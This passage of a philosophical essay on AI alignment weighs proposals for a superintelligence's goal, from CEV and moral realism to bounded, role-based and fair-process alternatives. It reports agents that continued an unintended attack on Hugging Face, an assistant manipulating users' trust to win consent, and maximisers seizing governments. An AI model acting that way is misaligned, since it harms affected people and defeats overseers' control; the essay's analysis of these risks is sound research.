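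Realism also does not guarantee that a machine would act on moral facts. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* discusses Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. If the thesis is true, designers would have to give a superintelligence the goal of doing right, even if it could easily discover what is right.

If relativism is true, the instruction is incomplete. A machine could follow its designers' standard, their society's or each person's own, and choosing between these means deciding whose values count. Constructivism provides a goal if the process of reflection is specified precisely enough, but moral rightness then becomes much like CEV. If two orders of reflection lead Maya to opposite conclusions about freedom and security, a constructivist has to decide which order counts or accept that neither answer is uniquely right.

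Under error theory, a machine designed to do what is right would be like Tegmark's machine designed to save souls. Every action would score the same unless the machine still assigned a small probability to the existence of moral facts, in which case that probability would determine everything it did.

Non-cognitivists think someone who calls slavery wrong is expressing an attitude or a plan. Some of them, known as quasi-realists, say we can still call moral claims true in the ordinary sense. But a machine would need moral attitudes of its own before it could make such claims, and those attitudes would depend on how people built and trained it.

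As a fallback, Bostrom proposed that the machine switch to CEV or shut down if it considers it sufficiently probable that there are no suitable moral truths independent of anyone's standpoint. Designers would have to choose the threshold, and their choice could matter enormously. With a threshold of 50%, a drop from 51% to 49% in the probability the machine assigns to such truths would switch it from acting on its best estimate of them to acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes.

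### Right but unwanted

Doing what is right could be terrible for humans. Suppose an action is right only if no other available action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

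Bostrom considered a second, less demanding proposal, "moral permissibility". Among morally permissible actions, the machine would choose one that humanity's CEV would prefer. It would shut down safely if any part of this instruction had no clear meaning, if moral realism were false, or if its makers had acted wrongly in building it with this goal.

How much this helps depends on how many actions are permissible. Suppose we score four futures from 0 to 100, once by the true morality and once by humanity's extrapolated wishes.

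| Future | Moral score | Score by humanity's CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 100 | 0 |
| Hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way | Just under 100 | 80 |
| Humans and other minds flourish together | 60 | 90 |
| Humans flourish by exploiting digital minds | 10 | 100 |

An AI following CEV alone would choose exploitation, and one following moral rightness would choose hedonium everywhere. If any future with a moral score of at least 50 is permissible, an AI following moral permissibility would choose the future where humans and other minds flourish together. If only the best future is permissible, it would also choose hedonium everywhere.

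Bostrom preferred to set aside the Milky Way for people and animals and let hedonium fill the other hundred billion or so galaxies. This would give up only about one part in a hundred billion of the achievable moral value. He admitted that this preference does not give morality absolute priority, but thought it was consistent with giving it great weight.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström shared Bostrom's preference for reserving the Milky Way but denied that someone who gave morality great weight could choose it. What happens in other galaxies is the same either way, so he thought it irrelevant to the choice. In his illustration, the reserve means having 10^24 thriving beings in the Milky Way instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He compared the appeal to fractions to justifying a murder by pointing out that seven billion other people are still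 alive.

One commenter in Grace's discussion replied that no finite loss matters in an infinite universe, but another objected that no finite action would then matter either. Moral uncertainty is a better defence of the reserve. Suppose the machine gives a 90% chance to the theory that favours hedonium, and a 10% chance to a theory on which losing human civilisation would waste half of all possible value. If it measures losses under each theory as a fraction of the most value possible under that theory, the reserve has an expected loss of about 0.9 × 10^-11 and an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This defence works only if designers can justify measuring losses as fractions. If they used absolute amounts of pleasure instead, the loss under hedonism might outweigh the gain.

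Häggström also imagined that hedonism is true and that every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure. The best possible world would then contain no sentient beings, and the machine would try to exterminate them all. Many people report being mostly happy, but he suggested that evolution might have given us delusions about our own happiness.

A defender of moral rightness could say that people who understood that hedonium was right would want it. That might be so if recognising something as right always brings some desire for it. But that desire might be weaker than their wish to live, in which case the outcome would be right but humans would not want it, even on reflection.

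Bostrom also considered telling the machine to do whatever people would have had most reason to ask of it. Designers would then not have to choose between morality and people's wishes. But some philosophers think that people always have most reason to do what is morally best, and if so, this instruction would have the same result as telling the machine to do what is morally right.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

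Yudkowsky's metaethics, developed in 2008 in essays such as *Morality as Fixed Computation*, defines rightness in terms of extrapolated wishes. He rejects the suggestion that designers can just tell a machine to compute what is "right". According to Arbital, they "need to put an actual computable question in there, not a word". Someone who is sure that a machine counting paperclips is not computing rightness must already know something about the question, and could try to make that knowledge explicit.

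As Arbital explains his view, a person who asks what is right is asking what her fully extrapolated self would want. Her present mind determines which standard she means by "right", but that standard stays the same if her mind changes. Similarly, if someone rewires a calculator so that pressing 2 + 3 displays 6, the sum of 2 and 3 is still 5, and the calculator now computes something other than their sum.

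A pill that made everyone love murder would not make murder right. Suppose people's extrapolated standard gives a murder −100 today but would give it +10 after they took the pill. A machine that satisfied whatever standard people had at the time would have a reason to hand out the pill, but one that used today's standard would still score the murder at −100. Using today's standard therefore answers the objection that a machine could satisfy people by rewiring them, provided the machine identifies that standard before it changes anyone.

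Yudkowsky's view also implies that what is right cannot differ from what people would want on reflection. If a person's fully extrapolated self would reject hedonium, then hedonium is not right in that person's sense of the word. A realist would object that he has changed the subject, because a whole species could reflect perfectly by its own standards and still be wrong. The view also implies that two people whose extrapolated wishes differ mean different things by "right", so some of their moral arguments are not about a shared question. Arbital accepts that people probably do not all have exactly the same moral question in mind.

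If extrapolating from Maya's present mind can lead to two opposite conclusions, the machine also has no single, fixed standard to use. Bostrom does not rely on Yudkowsky's metaethics. He notes that one can use CEV to approximate whatever has ultimate value, or adopt it without making any claim about ethics.

### Enoch's challenge

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks wishes make things valuable should correct the wishes first. Replacing the battery in a watch makes sense because the watch might show the wrong time. But if the watch's reading determined the time, it could not be wrong, and accuracy would be no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, correcting wishes makes sense if things have value independently of them and the wishes are evidence of that value. But if wishes are what make things valuable, Enoch argued, there seems to be no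 reason to prefer the corrected ones.

His challenge creates a dilemma for designers. If the corrections in CEV help a machine find values that exist independently of what people wish for, the machine should aim at those values and treat people's wishes as evidence of them. If no such values exist, the corrections need another justification.

One obvious justification for correcting people's wishes is that corrected wishes give more plausible answers. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible and would be miserable. Enoch agreed that corrected wishes do better in such cases, but replied that many theories could fit our judgments equally well, so fitting them is not enough. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, doubts that defenders of corrected wishes are simply rigging their theories to get the answers they want,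 because they would hardly choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

Sobel's own answer is that a misinformed wish is, in a sense, for the thing as the person falsely imagines it rather than for the thing itself. He compares correcting such a wish to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. They don't need to know in advance which flavour she ought to prefer, because they only give her an accurate impression of each and her own liking decides the result.

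This is a convincing reason to correct Fred's belief about which box contains the diamond. It is a weaker reason for the parts of CEV that change the person as well as her information, such as having "grown up farther together" with others. Someone who becomes kinder by living among kind people may not have had any false beliefs about cruelty before. Designers could say that she wanted to become kinder, but that appeals to a wish about her character rather than to Sobel's argument about accurate information.

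Enoch also conceded that his objection does not defeat a theorist who thinks ordinary talk about value is confused and proposes a reformed version. Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of corrected wishes present their theories as reforms of this kind. A designer can take the same position, because choosing a machine's goal does not require a claim about what "good" has always meant. But people who reject the reformed version would still have a reason to reject the machine.

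Enoch responded to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that a theory based on people's attitudes does have to correct those attitudes, but not in the way its defenders usually suppose.

### If evolution shaped moral beliefs

Even if there are moral truths, people may have no reliable way to know them. Dale and Saad illustrate this with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that he once took a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it.

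Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on our moral beliefs by appealing to the influence of natural selection on them. Selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths that are independent of our attitudes would have helped them do so. If she is right, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our moral beliefs to match those truths.

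On the most ambitious version of the debunking argument, human values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. A designer might respond by telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. Dale and Saad point out that this does not escape the argument, because choosing to follow that theory is itself based on a value judgment. They do not endorse the ambitious version. Debunking arguments are extremely controversial, and some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. A less ambitious version might show only that our moral categories are slightly wrong, in which case a machine that used them could still produce a tolerable future.

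Street's solution was constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on our attitudes. Facts about etiquette depend on our attitudes, and different attitudes would have produced different facts, so nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette. If morality works the same way, there is no independent moral truth that evolution could have caused us to miss. Dale and Saad doubt that this solves the problem, because constructivism is itself a claim about the nature of morality, and evolution may have distorted our judgment about that too. Learning how a belief evolved could also change what we conclude on reflection. For example, someone who thinks it is always wrong to waste food might give up that belief after learning where it came from.

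The same could happen in CEV, since people who "knew more" would know how their values evolved. Dale and Saad suggest that debunking could also affect whose wishes count. If humans are biased against digital minds only because their ancestors cooperated with other humans, the bias is a poor reason to leave digital minds out of the extrapolation base.

Some philosophers use these arguments selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, and Joshua Greene argues that moral rules have less justification than judgments based on consequences. A machine that accepted both arguments might move towards maximising everyone's welfare impartially, and so perhaps towards hedonium.

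A machine could also apply debunking arguments to its own values. It would know that humans had shaped them, often by methods that do not track moral truth. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant ideas from its training, because a capable machine could rediscover them. It might even take their absence as a sign that the missing arguments would justify changing its values. They think a machine should err on the side of changing its values too little, since one wrong change could make a safe machine catastrophic, and they want overseers to be able to correct its mistakes. This is prudent, but it conflicts with the original idea of letting a superintelligence follow moral reasoning wherever it leads.

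Their parliamentary approach would give power to a group of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. To test it, they suggest training three copies of GPT-4, one to reason like a utilitarian, one like a believer in moral rules and one like a defender of common sense. Researchers would show the copies invented evidence that evolution alone explains why humans think premature death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The design passes if at least one copy votes no. But the protection depends on the members making different mistakes, and three copies of one model may share a weakness despite their assigned outlooks.

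## Whether a complete specification is possible, or necessary

Designers have to make some value judgments of their own before a machine can begin, whether they start from preferences, extrapolated wishes or moral truth. Three papers from 2026 argue that a complete statement of human values is impossible, however much more work is done. "Impossible" can mean four things in this debate.

| Claim | What it means | What could still be true |
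|---|---|---|
| No function is correct | Human values do not determine a single ranking of all outcomes | Many rankings fit those values well |
| Nobody can write one down | A correct ranking exists, but people cannot describe it | A machine could learn it, or designers could point to it indirectly |
| No machine can compute one exactly | No machine can score every outcome or be sure of finding the best | Good approximations are available |
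| People cannot agree on one | Whatever ranking someone proposes, others will reject it | One of the rankings is correct |

Chess shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Players agree on the aim and the rules fit on a page, but no computer can check every possible game.

### Spizzirri's specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues from three premises:

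- Facts about what people choose do not entail what anyone ought to do.
- Human values are plural, and some of them have no common measure.
- Any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world, because a powerful system changes the world it acts in.

Spizzirri concludes that optimising towards a formal statement of values, whether a utility function or a written constitution, cannot by itself produce robust alignment. Alignment is robust if the system keeps the same commitments as it becomes more capable and independent and meets unfamiliar situations.

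Hume's premise about facts holds, so nobody can infer the right utility function from a record of behaviour alone. But designers can add a moral assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed they must. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap between facts and values, since even the assumption that people have a utility function is a value commitment. That is true, but there may still be a good moral defence of the assumption.

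The premise about plural values, which comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is controversial, though the woman choosing between a professorship and a bank job gives it some support. If it is true, no complete ranking is the only correct one. Spizzirri thinks that a machine choosing between options with no correct ranking would have to use hidden weights, ask people every time, or choose arbitrarily and so give up the claim to follow human values. The inference from choosing arbitrarily to giving up that claim is weak, because the woman can take either job without betraying anything she cares about. An arbitrary choice is harder to defend to other people who have to live with it, so plural values are a bigger problem for a criterion's acceptability than for its desirability.

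Spizzirri supports the premise about a changing world with the example of an assistant that must get users' consent, which its designers define as explicit approval. The assistant becomes part of people's lives and builds their trust, because trusting users are easier to assist. They then approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has met the definition, but its own influence has made their approval less meaningful. This is a strong objection to narrow definitions, but it doesn't show that every definition would fail. Designers could define consent as what users would approve if they understood how the assistant had influenced them, though that would bring in the difficulties of extrapolation.

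Spizzirri adds that the remedies for these problems undermine one another. Learning values from data requires people's values to converge, and weighing conflicting values requires a moral basis for the weights. Storing the learned or weighted values requires concepts that keep their meaning, and regular updates would, in Spizzirri's words, produce only "a moving trap".

The problem is circular only if designers have to solve each part of it completely. People's choices already converge on not wanting to be killed, even though nobody has settled how to weigh liberty against equality. Designers can also update a specification, if each version is good enough to last until the next and the machine accepts the revision. A superintelligence that already maximises the first version may not accept it, and the circularity argument is strongest in that case. Spizzirri presents the trap as a limit on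 what current methods can achieve, and allows that partly specifying processes and constraints may work. Spizzirri prefers a system that develops values through interaction, as children do, but someone would still have to choose its environment and decide what counts as success.

### Heylighen's argument from computation

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a complete utility function is beyond any physical computer:

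- The value of a real decision depends on a vast number of variables that affect one another.
- The number of possible outcomes therefore grows exponentially.
- No computer could examine them all, even if it used every particle in the universe.
- So nobody can specify a complete utility function.

A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can be played in about 4 × 10^88 ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10^2000 forms.

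The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because a short rule can apply to an enormous number of things. For example, a function can score each 500-word answer by how many times it contains the letter "e". This function covers all 10^2000 possible answers, and a computer can score any one of them instantly. The best answer is also easy to find, because it repeats the word with the most e's.

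The argument does show that a machine with a complicated goal could not be sure of finding the best outcome. It would have to use heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising options. A superintelligence would then bring about an outcome that its function ranked very high, though perhaps not the highest. That should be enough if the function is good, but a bad function could still lead to a terrible outcome.

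Heylighen also argues that a single-minded maximiser would be too ineffective to be dangerous. Language models can ignore most possibilities because they have learned people's sense of what is relevant, and he thinks they learned people's values with it. A model asked to maximise paperclip production would therefore never suggest using human bodies. A machine made to pursue only paperclips would lose this sense of relevance and be unable to tell which possible obstacles, from rust to nesting birds, mattered.

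But knowing which steps are relevant to a goal is different from caring about the people those steps affect. Capable models also do things that people would reject. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but continued it. One of them reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

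### Großmann's moving target

Großmann's first claim is that human values define no unique, fixed target. The argument divides the difficulty into three problems.

The normative problem is to decide what the target should be. Even a modest target requires judgment. To remove gender bias from a program's word associations, researchers had to decide which links were harmful stereotypes. They deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

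The epistemic problem is that nobody knows enough about what people want or what an action will cause. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work seems harmless, but the knowledge becomes dangerous when a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction.

One problem is that values change over time, partly because of AI. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day may become more willing to let them make decisions.

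The epistemic problem is real, but it isn't a reason to think that no utility function is correct. Expected utility is meant to guide choices when the outcomes are uncertain, and a good function can lead to a bad result through bad luck. Großmann relies on a similar point elsewhere in the paper. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later did great harm, it would be odd to conclude that the AI had been misaligned all along.

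Changes in what people want are a more limited problem than they seem, because a rule such as "do what each person asks today" can stay the same while people's requests change. These changes become dangerous when the machine can cause them, as when an assistant led Bob to believe in conspiracy theories.

That leaves the normative problem, which does support the claims that no single function is correct and that people cannot agree on one. But a satisfactory criterion need not be unique. If several would lead to futures that people want, designers could choose any of them.

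### From imperfect to unsatisfactory

Even if no function captures human values perfectly, one might still be satisfactory. For example, freedom and equality might have no common measure, and what people care about might be consistent with giving freedom any weight from 1/4 to 3/4 and equality the rest.

| Future | Freedom | Equality | Worth if freedom gets 1/4 | Worth if freedom gets 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
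| Balanced | 90 | 85 | 86.25 | 88.75 |
| Unregulated | 100 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which future is best depends on which of the permitted weights are used, so no single function is correct. But the balanced future scores at least 86 under all of them, and a machine could choose it without deciding which weights to use.

The example is easy because it lists every value that matters. If all the permitted functions left out privacy, a future without privacy could score well on every one of them. An imperfect criterion is much safer if the machine does not maximise it without limit, or if people can correct the criterion after seeing some results.

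### Karnofsky's objection

In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that any machine built to maximise a supposedly friendly function would be extremely dangerous. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes his argument. He imagined that the institute had what it considered an airtight proof that its machine's utility function was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute switched the machine on.

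Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan would allow none. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography from Wei Dai, another forum member. Cryptographers often prove that a system is secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. Defining friendliness seems harder, and researchers would not have decades of practice in which to improve.

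Some of the failures he feared involve failing to install the intended goal, which we are assuming engineers can avoid. But a utility function could match its designers' intentions exactly and still be catastrophic in a way they had not foreseen. Adding reviewers may not help, because they may all share the blind spot that caused the mistake. If each of 100 reviewers instead had an independent 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that they would all miss it would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

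One reader replied that trying and failing is no worse than not trying, because a machine built without any attempt at friendliness would almost certainly be unfriendly. This is a good reason to study friendliness, but a weaker reason to switch on a machine meant to be friendly, because Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build tools than agents. Tools, roughly, are systems that give people information instead of acting on their own.

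Another reader expected that machines better than humans at formal reasoning would arrive first and could help with the proofs. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, so they might well find errors in a proof of friendliness. But even a flawless proof that a function meets a definition of friendliness would not show that the definition is right.

### Systems without unlimited power

Carlsmith would consider the alignment problem solved if people could build superintelligent agents, avoid a harmful takeover by them, and get the main benefits of superintelligence, at least partly from those agents. He thinks theorists have often set the wrong standard by looking for a system that people would happily trust with unlimited power, or happily allow to maximise its values as hard as possible.

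His main reason is that the stricter standard allows no corrections, so designers would have to foresee every occasion on which they might later want to stop or change the machine. He also doubts that anyone needs so much control over the future. Earlier generations never had it, and people did not think it was necessary for the future to go well. In everyday life, people treat one another decently by following shared norms, without knowing what anyone would want after endless reflection. They want different things and would resist being killed or brainwashed, but very few try to take over the world. He also suspects that "values on reflection" may not be a well-defined object.

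An honest oracle, a system that answers questions truthfully, might provide most of what people hoped to get from extrapolation. They could ask it whether they would regret a plan once they understood it, or what ten copies of someone would conclude after debating the plan. Carlsmith thinks the answers to all such questions would contain nearly everything there is to know about a person's idealised values, though the person would still have to decide which answers to follow.

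This approach needs workable concepts of honesty, manipulation and harmful takeover, but not a complete utility function. It leaves people to decide later which long-term future to aim for. The comparison with everyday life would no longer hold if one system could overpower everyone else. Carlsmith therefore wants to avoid situations in which a single system could easily take over, though he accepts that it may take one superintelligent agent to stop another.

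### Limited tasks

Designers could give each system a limited task. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for such tasks. A company might ask for a solar cell that costs less than a set amount and lasts thirty years, then test the result. Carlsmith expects that people with help from AI could check many valuable products this way, even a cure for cancer, if they can also rule out faked data.

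Limited tasks still involve value judgments. The cheapest solar cell might contain a toxic metal, so someone has to decide how much pollution is acceptable. A function that works for one task may be a poor guide to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that reward models usually learn how good something is of its kind, such as how well an answer follows instructions, rather than whether it is good for the user overall. Großmann adds that systems that each behave as intended can still cause harm together. Society would have to keep deciding which tasks to set and when to stop, so relying on limited tasks delays the larger question, perhaps indefinitely.

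### Tolerable bounds

Heylighen takes another alternative from Ross Ashby, a cybernetics pioneer who studied how systems regulate themselves. Ashby thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, not maximizing one quantity. Living things work roughly like this. An animal's thirst, pain and sense of taste each respond to a different danger, and Heylighen argues that no part of the animal combines them into a single score. These mechanisms also restrain one another, so the animal rarely goes to extremes to meet one need.

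A machine could likewise keep the climate, food supplies and personal freedom within agreed ranges. Once a variable was inside its range, the machine would have no reason to sacrifice anything else to improve it further.

But bounds alone don't prevent extreme behaviour. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if every variable stays within its limits and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that everything stays within limits. If a modest plan has a probability of 0.99, and seizing control of every government raises it to 0.9999, a maximiser will seize control. Designers could tell the machine to accept any plan above 0.98. That removes the reason to prefer the extreme plan, but the machine might still happen to choose it, so the designers would also need a way to measure how drastic a plan is.

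The designers must choose the variables and their limits, and a variable they leave out can take any value. Even a complete list might not be enough for a good future. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that research focused on avoiding harm leaves a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", with nothing to steer a system towards human flourishing. They compare this to psychology when it studied illness but not well-being. They want AI systems to actively support flourishing, but want people and communities to decide for themselves what it means.

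A defender of bounds could answer that the undirected region is an advantage, because bounds would specify what a machine must prevent and leave people to decide what to pursue. The bounds would have to exclude disasters that nobody has thought of while still leaving room for people to disagree about what to pursue.

### A floor of honesty, accuracy and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should not train AI on everyone's combined preferences, because many widespread preferences are harmful. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They propose a minimum standard for every system, which they call a floor. A system should aim at competence, meaning that it actually solves the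 user's problem, subject to three constraints:

- Accuracy: its claims match the facts.
- Honesty: it does not assert what it represents as false, or mislead people to win their approval.
- Lawfulness: it does not help people evade rules that should apply predictably to everyone.

Above the floor, systems can adapt to local customs and to disagreements such as growth against conservation.

Because honesty is a constraint, a system cannot trade it for better results. Exaggerating a treatment's chances of success might encourage a patient to keep taking it, and a system trained only to improve the patient's health would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan would let the system choose what to emphasize, as an honest doctor does, but not lie. It could draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If no honest and lawful answer would help, it can refuse.

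Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that these standards are Western by arguing that each has an external benchmark. Researchers can check a forecast against events, and a stated level of confidence against the system's own probabilities, without asking what a population prefers. The standards are therefore measurable, but putting them above values such as loyalty or kindness is still a value judgment. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that this judgment belongs to a tradition, and argue that people everywhere need accuracy, honesty and predictable rules to achieve almost any goal.

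A minimum standard of honesty, accuracy and lawfulness may exclude less than its proponents hope. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant that met the standard could help a parent there carry it out, unless its designers had also decided that the child's welfare outweighs the parent's wishes.

The gap would matter more for a superintelligence. It could truthfully announce a plan to buy all the world's farmland, and carry it out legally while people starved. Kazeev and Phan present their floor partly as a set of preconditions for CEV, and add that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override honesty. The floor might be a good set of limits on a system that already had a decent goal, but it does not provide that goal.

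### Norms for different roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For example, a good tutor sometimes withholds an answer so that a pupil can work it out, while a good search engine provides it at once. Neither system needs a ranking of all possible futures to meet its standards.

Roles don't remove the need to reason about values, because norms can conflict and new cases arise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest drawing on existing formal methods, such as deontic logic for deriving duties from other duties and argumentation frameworks for finding which claims can be accepted together when some arguments defeat others. These methods can make reasoning more consistent, but their conclusions still depend on the norms people put in.

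Someone also has to decide who takes part in the negotiation. Kazeev and Phan worry that a negotiation among people with harmful values would approve those values. In a society where most people accept bribery, the agreed standard for a government assistant might permit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could exclude such results by restricting what people may agree to, but they would then need to justify the restriction.

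This proposal is most convincing for roles people already understand, because centuries of teaching and medicine have shown what makes a good teacher or doctor. Nobody has comparable experience of what makes a good ruler of the galaxy, so the proposal works only as long as nobody creates that role.

### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, not to identify the true moral principles. He explored three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people with different moral outlooks already share, such as basic human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. The third is to combine people's views democratically.

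In a lecture at the University of Oxford in January 2025, he criticised the idea that AI should simply follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. He thought these standards give too little guidance when a system's actions affect several people, and ignore the need to justify those actions to them. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling instead propose aligning AI with whatever principles a fair process produces.

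Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Processes that each seem fair to some people can lead to different choices. Suppose one policy gives 99 people a benefit of 10 and one person a benefit of 1, and another gives all 100 people a benefit of 8. A majority would vote for the first. Behind a veil of ignorance, someone who maximises her expected benefit would also choose the first, worth 9.91 on average, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off person would choose the second.

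People would then have to interpret the agreed principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons people make when training models. Many important choices therefore become visible only in a model's behaviour once people are using it. A fair process would have to continue after the system was running, with people reviewing its decisions and revising the principles.

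A fair process does better than the other proposals on acceptability, because people who lose a fair vote have some reason to accept the result. It could settle who decides and how, but not whether the outcome is desirable, since a fair process can still make a terrible mistake.

### A long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, thinking about what to do with the future. During this long reflection, people would avoid irreversible steps such as dividing up the galaxies. The idea resembles the starting process in CEV, except that people would do the reflecting themselves instead of having a machine predict their conclusions.

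This proposal openly delays answering the question. The delay could be valuable because people could correct one century's errors in the next. A hundred years would also be a small part of a future that might last billions of years. But waiting would harm people alive today if advanced technology could otherwise have cured their diseases or greatly extended their lives.

A long reflection would also need rules from the beginning. Someone would have to decide which steps count as irreversible and stop people from taking them. For example, letting colonists leave for another star might permanently change who controls the future, but forbidding them would require a powerful authority that might never give up its power. People would also need to agree on which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, because a century of skilful propaganda could produce an untrustworthy consensus.

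A superintelligence could help enforce such rules, but its designers would have to give it a goal that protected the reflection without influencing the result. They would have to make far fewer judgments to specify that goal than to rank every possible future. They would still have to specify when the reflection was over, because it might never end if everyone had to agree first.
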